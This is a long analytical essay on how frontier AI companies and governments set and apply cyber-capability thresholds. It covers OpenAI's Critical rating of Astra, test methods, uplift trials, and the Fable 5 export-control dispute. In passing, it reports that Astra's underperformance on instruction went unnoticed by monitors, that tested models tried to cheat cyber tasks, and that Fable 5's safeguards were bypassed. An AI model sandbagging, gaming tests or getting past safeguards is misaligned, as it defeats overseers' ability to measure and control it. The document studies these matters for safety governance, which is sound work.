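Imagine two careful analysts with the same test records and the same company policy.

In case B, the model reliably writes exploits for flaws that vendors have already patched. The first analyst puts it at OpenAI's High level because many water utilities haven't installed the patches, which makes the flaws "operationally relevant", and because the model replaces the scarce expert who used to write the exploits. Her colleague objects that OpenAI refers to automating discovery as well as exploitation, and the model didn't discover these flaws. She replies that OpenAI introduces this with the word "including", so automating both is only an example of removing a bottleneck. Both readings are defensible.

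In case C, a model finds a zero-day in a popular web server and writes code to prove it. Whether this meets Amazon's threshold depends on how skilled the user was, because an expert's success is weak evidence of what a moderately skilled person could do. One flaw clearly falls short of the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's Critical level. But OpenAI gives no number, so the analysts could disagree about whether a model that had done the same to five products would qualify, and about whether a web browser is a critical system.

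In case D, the model breaks into a well-defended bank by itself, using techniques that every professional knows. Meta's Cyber 1 applies because it has no novelty requirement. OpenAI's Critical level requires "novel strategies" unless the model has also built a stock of zero-days. One analyst thinks a new combination of old techniques is novel, and the other doesn't. The classification matters because OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a High model before outside release, but requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

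### Unskilled attackers and states

The Forum observes that the frameworks mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally set no threshold for how much a model helps highly skilled, well-funded groups. It suggests that there may be less reason to worry about those groups because they might gain less from the models at first and might give more weight to international norms. But it accepts that they could do the greatest harm.

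This omission is serious for national security. A model could let a foreign intelligence service's best team do a year's work in three months, yet provide no uplift to low-skilled actors because it is too hard for them to use well. A defence ministry could still consider it among the most important models. The second half of Microsoft's Critical level does cover expert attackers. OpenAI's levels mention no attacker, so they can apply to states, and the company says it considered well-resourced actors when it assessed Astra.

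### OpenAI's classification of Astra

OpenAI has applied its top cyber threshold to a model once, and it has described doing so in unusual detail. In December 2025, it was already planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026.

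On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

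OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

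OpenAI published the firm classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had got a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so the expert-led tests are better evidence. In those, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and could supervise it but not offer ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the sandbox of a widely used browser, though that copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it needed no more than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

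An outside tester, the security company Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. This may not contradict OpenAI's results, because Irregular may use "fully hardened" for something stricter than the official release of a browser. Still, the two expert teams described the same model's performance against hardened targets quite differently. The evidence supports the word "many" only if one counts generously and accepts browsers and phones as critical systems. OpenAI had good reason to be generous, because the alternative was to treat a model with these abilities as only High.

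Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a model rated Critical only after judging that safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting without permission.

OpenAI judged that they had. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, and further filters check its answers. OpenAI planned to introduce a vetted-access programme for advanced cyber work, called Daybreak Blue, after the initial group of testers. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Vetted users can therefore get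 far more help with this kind of work than ordinary users, although the model and its classification are the same.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls, which is less than the rule seems to require but can be consistent with it, because OpenAI decides what the standard contains. The company could write the standard in August and continue any work that met it. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against, because OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report on which its leaders based the release.

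### The "cannot rule out" standard

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that it could not show that Astra lacked the dangerous abilities, but did not claim that Astra had them. OpenAI describes this approach as a precaution that it has also taken with other models, even without direct evidence that they had crossed a threshold. The approach reverses the usual burden of proof, under which someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. The developer instead has to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model falls short.

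There are good reasons to tighten controls before the evidence is firm. A test result shows only the minimum a model can do, since a model that fails may succeed with better tools or more time. Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on certain tests, the company's monitors often failed to notice. At least while a model is still in the laboratory, a few weeks of needless precautions are far less harmful than the possible escape of a system that can break into hardened networks. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence on Astra, the stricter controls would have started more than three weeks later.

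This standard depends on tests that can rule a capability out, however, and a test that every new model passes can't do that. OpenAI has retired two tests that it used for the High level because its models had reached the top of the scale. If this keeps happening to other tests, nearly every new frontier model will fall under "cannot be ruled out", and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic (2026) met the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

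It is also unclear how much doubt is enough. OpenAI calls its decisions a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a less careful company could claim to have ruled out the danger after its model failed a few weak tests. A company can choose to hold its own model to this standard, but a government that used it to ban a model would be asking the company to prove a negative, perhaps to officials who had not said what proof they would accept.

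### How specific the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic outside review of twelve companies' frameworks. It scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs its risks. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and the researchers' reasoning.

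The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to impossible standards. The study appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. It measured written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore, and the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and colleagues. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that matters most here, because anyone can check it against the companies' own wording.

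Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A full definition would give both a severity and a probability, but the companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's figures for deaths and damage define the severity, but not how likely such an event would have to be before OpenAI held a model back.

The vagueness may also have legal effects. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. If a company promises to prevent "meaningful" uplift, it would be very hard to show that it had broken that promise.

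The companies have reasons for avoiding precise commitments. When Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in 2024, it argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one first. Its current policy calls lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety. This position has some support because cyber tests go out of date quickly, and a pass mark written in 2024 would probably be useless now.

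The other reason is competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company now says that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The problem is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and all its rivals could make it too.

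Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Under the current frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

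## What cyber tests can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold comes from five kinds of test, which range from puzzles that a computer can mark in seconds to trials with more than a hundred human volunteers.

### Five kinds of test

The most common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, a format that security professionals also use for training and competitions. The tester hides a random string of characters, called the flag, where the model can reach it only by breaking in. In a typical task, the model gets the address of a small website and has to exploit a flaw in the site to extract the flag from its database. A computer can mark the result, because the model either produces the string or doesn't. Each CTF tests one skill or a short series of them, and the model starts with the information that there is a way in.

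Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws in real software. A tester might give the model the source code of a small web server and ask it to find a known flaw and write an input that triggers it. The tester can then run that input on both the flawed and repaired versions, since a genuine exploit works only on the flawed one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic has cited CyberGym and OpenAI has cited CVE-Bench. Of the five kinds of test, this is the closest to writing the exploit in case B.

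Cyber ranges test whether a model can keep a long attack going. In "The Last Ones", a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network. It must then complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Long attacks are hard because each step is another chance to fail. A model that got each of the 32 steps right 95% of the time and could never retry would finish only about one attempt in five.

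In expert red-teaming, security specialists choose the targets and methods themselves. A specialist might ask the model to break out of a browser's sandbox, watch where it gets stuck, and give it better tools. This can uncover abilities that nobody had written a test for. But the results depend on the team. OpenAI's specialists and Irregular's had rather different findings about Astra.

A controlled uplift trial measures people's performance instead of the model's. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same break-in task, and let only one group use AI. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift.

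### How fast the scores have risen

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Models have since completed every task in Cybench, a public set of these challenges that several companies had used to track progress.

AISI measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought that this task length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would increase it almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos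 Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than even the faster trend predicted.

AISI could not tell whether a new trend had begun, partly because its tasks had become too easy for the models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. Many of the task lengths are also experts' estimates, since AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks.

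Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that the length of hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling about every four months. The agreement is reassuring, but all three groups measure task length in much the same way, so a flaw in that method could affect all three estimates.

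The ranges stayed difficult for models longer than the puzzles did. In AISI's results from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results are relevant to a dispute about how exceptional Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. The two models did perform differently on the cyber ranges, but the evidence is not conclusive. With ten attempts each, a gap of six to three could easily be chance, so Cooling Tower is the better evidence of a difference.

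Developers have released stronger models since May, so AISI's two ranges may no longer distinguish the best from the rest. Models have the clearest room to improve on private tests such as Irregular's seven hardest challenges, none of which Astra solved. But a test can't rank models if they all pass or all fail. A test that they all fail is useful mainly for showing when a model first succeeds.

### From a score to a threshold decision

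The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use many tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one result is unlikely to settle the question. Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses, and the Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

A test can also give too high a score because the model may have seen the solutions in its training data, as OpenAI suspected with Astra. Writing new challenges and keeping them secret avoids this problem for a while, but then outsiders can't check whether the challenges are any good. A captured flag also doesn't always show the skill the tester had in mind, because models look for shortcuts. All five models that AISI tested for cheating tried to get around the rules of its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

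Other choices make the score too low. AISI limits each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and it thinks the models would do better with more.

The software around the model also matters. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only 1 of 18 models could carry out a full attack, but that software connecting a model to tools and memory can greatly improve its results. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cyber services, but AISI also says its own simple set-up limits what models can do.

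Most ranges also leave out defenders. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. Success on these ranges therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a defended network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers had success rates of 41 to 100% across several sets of ranges that had no AI defenders. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network of about 15 machines, the attacker controlled none of them at the end. On a company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model that can run on an organisation's own computers did as well on the military network. On the company network, it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours.

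This is good evidence that undefended ranges overstate how well an attack would work against an alert defender. It doesn't show how the same attack would fare against a water utility with two IT staff and no AI defender, for which an undefended range may be fairly realistic.

### The RAND trial

Few researchers have run uplift trials for hacking. The most informative so far is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted security challenges that included three complete attacks of varying difficulty. Only half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

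Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this could also be due to chance.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, perhaps because it taught them the basics or encouraged them to keep going. Half the people with AI access had at least one request refused, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and people who got around those safeguards might have done better.

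The trial suggests that a chatbot from 2025 did not turn many beginners into competent intruders within a working day. It does not show that AI was useless to attackers, because with 157 people divided by both skill and access to AI, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

That conclusion was out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. By April, RAND researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

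Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but the second study was not an uplift trial and included no novices. A beginner might give up at the first error message or pick a hopeless target. The change also shows why uplift trials are of limited use in decisions about a new model, because recruiting and testing people takes months, and by the end the developer may have replaced both the model and the way people use it.

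In a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises, however, experienced teams gained a great deal from using AI agents while weaker teams did worse, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest lasted three days and included 36 challenges, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 competing without them. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI mainly helps beginners, the danger most company thresholds address.

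### Looking for the costly steps

Most tests show what a model can do, but not whether it removes the obstacle that holds attackers back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by starting from the resources an attack requires. They work at Google DeepMind and had access to Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

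The researchers chose seven common attack patterns, such as phishing, from these and other records and divided each into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. They then identified bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, effort or knowledge, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets. Testers measure how much easier the model makes each of these stages, then combine the results into one score, which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

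Suppose a gang needs 2 days to research a company's staff, 60 days to build an exploit, and 3 days to find and copy the files it wants. A model that instantly does all the research saves the gang 2 days out of 65. A model that is no use for research but halves the time needed to build the exploit saves 30. An ordinary benchmark with equal numbers of research and exploit questions might rank the first model higher.

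The team wrote 50 new challenges and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. It solved 12, but none of the hardest. That score is now outdated, but the breakdown by type of challenge is more useful. The model solved 40% of the challenges that involved hiding from defenders and only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. Other tests had mostly focused on exploitation, so they would have missed the area where this model was strongest.

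The framework gives developers a better idea of what to test. It has no threshold above which a saving should cause concern, and the weights in the combined score are a matter of judgement.

### Turning test results into a probability of harm

Few developers have quantified what reduction in attackers' costs would be unacceptable. The coding company Magic has done so, with a threshold that includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) cite Magic's threshold in a survey of company thresholds. They argue that thresholds should instead be based on the probability of harm, and propose calculating that probability with a Bayesian network.

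A Bayesian network is a diagram of how things influence one another. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, and a table gives the probabilities of the second node's states for every state of the first. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the others.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. Their nodes include how well the model writes, how convincing the email is, who the attacker is, and how good the company's email filter is. The network ends with whether an employee opens the malicious email. They suggest several sources for the numbers:

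- **Experiments on people:** in a 2024 study, 54% of recipients clicked on the link in automated AI phishing emails, about as many as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing.
- **Tests of defences:** in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms.
- **Incident data:** an industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, though this doesn't show that AI caused the rise.
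- **Expert opinion:** where data is scarce, specialists estimate the probability, and a more confident estimate gets more weight.

Jackson and colleagues use the network as an illustration, not to estimate the real probability of harm. A simpler version, with a click on the link as the outcome, shows how the arithmetic would work. Its click rates of 12% and 54% come from the experiment, and the other numbers are invented. In this version, the filter stops 90% of ordinary phishing emails but only 80% of expert-quality ones, and analysts think there is a 50% chance that a new model writes at expert quality.

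An ordinary phishing email then has a 1.2% chance of getting past the company's filter and being clicked (10% of 12%), and an expert-quality one has a 10.8% chance (20% of 54%). For an email from the new model, the chance is the average of the two, 6%. If a new test makes the analysts 90% sure that the model writes at expert quality, the chance rises to 9.8%. But if the filter improves until it catches 97.25% of expert-quality emails, the chance for one of those emails falls to about 1.5%, slightly above the 1.2% for ordinary phishing. A capability test alone would not reveal that the same model is much less dangerous to a company with that filter.

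The method requires people to state their assumptions, so two analysts who disagree can identify which number they disagree about, but it does not make the numbers any better. In this example, only the click rates came from an experiment, and many more things must happen after a click to cause a disaster. Jackson and colleagues accept that there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability, and that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics.

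In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the harm from nine kinds of attack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, if 100 gangs each make 5 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI draws in 50 more gangs and doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $30 million a year.

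To link these quantities to AI, Murray and colleagues estimated how each would change for a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a test that uses real flaws. 2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. But human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one case, and the other estimates came from language models simulating experts. The language models' estimates of uplift tended to be lower than the humans'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Cybench is also now a poor input because models have completed it, so further improvement in hacking skill can't raise the score.

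### What a score implies about one answer

Suppose a model with top scores on all these tests writes an exploit for a patched flaw in a hospital's scheduling software. The scores give the provider good reason to think the code might work and to check it carefully. They don't show that the code works, that any hospital still lacks the patch, or that the user means harm.

A low score does not guarantee that a model is safe. A model that writes a working exploit 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 independent tries. An attacker with a copy of the target software can test each attempt on it and keep any that work.

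The tests also cover some of the five cases better than others. Vulnerability benchmarks are close to case B. Ranges are close to case D, except that most have no defenders. Expert red-teaming can cover case C if the specialists point the model at current software. None of the standard tests covers case E. A capture-the-flag exercise may include a cryptographic puzzle, but the puzzle's author put the weakness there. Solving it is weak evidence that a model can find a flaw in a cryptographic method that experts have studied for years.

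Anthropic has found that the riskiest users ask for different techniques than other users do, but it expects this difference to fade as more attackers use AI. It thinks the better sign of risk will then be the software attackers build around a model so that the model can link the stages of an attack on its own.

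## What an output adds to what attackers already have

A working exploit from a top-scoring model may give an attacker nothing new. The same code may already be on a hacking forum or in a standard testing tool, or another model may be able to write it. An output's marginal contribution is what it adds to those existing means. In June 2026, Anthropic used this idea to argue that Fable 5's reported outputs did not justify the US government's order, but officials rejected the argument.

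### The argument

The case for judging outputs by their marginal contribution has two premises:

1. An output matters to security only if it brings a serious harm closer for some actor, by making the harm more likely, sooner or larger.
2. An output does not bring a harm closer for an actor who could get the same help elsewhere.

If both are true, an output doesn't matter to security when everyone who might misuse it could get the same help elsewhere.

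The first premise is hard to dispute if it covers only the output. But an intelligence agency may also care who requested it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, the concern came from the attackers' apparent link to the Chinese state.

The second premise depends on what counts as "the same help". Someone with no technical training could learn to write exploits from free textbooks, but it might take three years, and most people would give up. A model that produces a finished exploit in ten minutes gives that person help the textbooks don't. A fair comparison therefore covers the time, money and skill each source requires, how often it works, and how likely the user is to get caught. Analysts must also compare the sources separately for each kind of attacker, since a research paper that helps a state's specialists may be useless to a beginner.

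An output that adds a lot to what attackers already have isn't necessarily a national security concern, because the police may still be able to handle the resulting harm.

### Ladders and gates

CSIS describes an attacker on a ladder that leads up to a gate, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be.

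The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that an easy break-in can cause serious harm. A leaked password was enough to get in, and the result was a regional fuel shortage. A museum's ticketing system might be much harder to break into, yet an attack on it would matter to almost nobody. Company thresholds that refer to "hardened" targets mostly measure how difficult a system the model can break into. They would miss a model that was only very good at finding neglected accounts like Colonial's.

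How much an output adds also depends on what else the attacker still needs. As CSIS points out, a model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges. Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, but code alone doesn't remove every obstacle. If a gang has no way into a hospital's internal network, an exploit for the hospital's scheduling software adds almost nothing until the gang buys or steals a password. For a gang that already has the password, the same exploit may be the last thing it needs.

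CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harm and the actor, list what that actor already has, and identify the bottleneck the model removes. They should then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also note which human steps and physical limits remain, and check whether the same ability helps defenders. CSIS likens this to the marginal-risk approach in NIST's guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

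This is a good list for testing a model before release, when evaluators can choose typical attackers and work through each one. A company deciding whether to answer a single request usually can't fill in the second item, because it doesn't know who the actor is or what they already have.

### A thousand novices and one state team

Most attacks have some chance of success without a model's help and a higher chance with it. One way to measure the model's marginal contribution is the increase in expected harm, which is the attack's chance of success multiplied by the damage it would cause. The numbers below are invented.

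| | 1,000 novices | One state team |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a successful attack | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% each | 30% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% each | 40% |
| Expected harm without the model | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected harm with the model | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Increase | $90 million | $500 million |

The model makes each novice ten times as likely to succeed and the state team only a third more likely, but it adds over five times as much expected harm through the state team as through the thousand novices. It would take more than 5,500 novices to match that. If the state team's chance of success rose from 30% to just 31.8%, a change too small for any test to detect reliably, that would add as much expected harm as the model adds through all thousand novices.

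Most companies build their thresholds around unskilled attackers. Such a threshold would catch the tenfold improvement among novices but might entirely miss the larger danger of helping skilled attackers. Evidence from uplift trials is likely to have the same gap, because beginners are much easier to recruit than a foreign state's best hackers.

The comparison assumes that the state team will attack. If there is only a 10% chance that its government orders the attack, the increase falls to $50 million, less than the novices add. The two increases are equal at 18%. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that states may respect international norms implies that this percentage is low. That may be true of a $5 billion attack on a power grid in peacetime, but it is much less plausible for espionage, which states carry out all the time.

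Expected harm is also the same for a hundred losses of $10 million as for one loss of $1 billion. A government has reason to treat these differently, because police and insurers can handle a steady run of the smaller losses, but the larger one could overwhelm them. So a national security threshold should probably give even more weight to skilled attackers than the expected-harm calculation does.

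### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53 contains a version of the criterion. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model produces if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

The exclusion clearly covers an explanation of a published flaw (case A). Whether it covers an exploit for a patched flaw (case B) depends on what is already public. If someone has posted a working exploit online, the model's version adds little. But if only the vendor's notice and the patch are public, a finished exploit is hardly in "similar form", even though an expert could derive it from them. The exclusion covers information, so it would not obviously apply to a break-in that the model carries out itself (case D), even if the techniques are familiar.

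Because this wording counts only sources other than foundation models, a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. Anthropic's main argument in June was of that kind.

### What Fable 5 produced

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

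*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

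On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) explains that the department let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported the restoration of Fable 5 the next day.

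Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the most detailed outside description of the outputs. Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The end result, after several manual steps, was a set of scripts for testing patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may refer to the same code, since one way to test a patch is to run an exploit against it.

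Most of this is case A, and the single demonstration is close to case B. The planted flaws are harder to classify. Nobody had published them, so the model wasn't repeating something it had read, and finding them is some evidence that it could find unknown flaws elsewhere. But nobody runs the code containing them, so the findings themselves were useless to an attacker.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

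Anthropic wanted its product back, and it did not publish how many attempts each model needed. Moussouris was not neutral either, since she had signed an open letter against the order. The finding does have some outside support. TechSpot reports that experts in CyberScoop said older Claude models and open Chinese models could already do what Amazon's report described. No official seems to have disputed this publicly. If the finding is right, the outputs in Amazon's report added nothing to what attackers already had, and the criterion would not have supported an order against them.

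### What officials replied

Anthropic made this argument to officials before the order arrived but did not persuade them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration before release.

The day after the order, White House adviser David Sacks said that Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He considered a way around them that let people operate a cyberweapon to be serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

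So the two sides were assessing different things. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report with what other models could produce. Sacks and the official were concerned with everything the underlying model could produce if its safeguards failed. A way past the safeguards can still matter when the outputs obtained have little value, because the same method might produce more harmful ones.

Anthropic replied that nobody had reached the dangerous material its safeguards protect. It deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure exposes only harmless material. It says the Amazon case was such a failure and revealed no ability unique to Mythos. By its account, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

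Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gives the opposite account, that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, it added a lot to what attackers already had, whatever the examples in the report contained. According to the South Korean outlet Digital Today, the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged that there was enough evidence. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, cites a Politico report that officials felt they had "proof".

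The public evidence favours Anthropic, because nobody has published an output from the episode that weaker models couldn't match. That doesn't settle the question, since a government that had seen such an output would have good reason to keep it secret. But an order of this size needed evidence that the safeguards had failed broadly, and the letter imposing it gave no specifics.

Officials also had reasons that the criterion doesn't address. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, though a source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything and at first received no details. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this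 in their conversations about Fable 5.

The government never publicly accepted that the outputs were harmless. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the 26 June letter, which cited "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners. According to Cyber Security News, the 30 June letter relied on Anthropic's promises to report risks and coordinate future releases, and on a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

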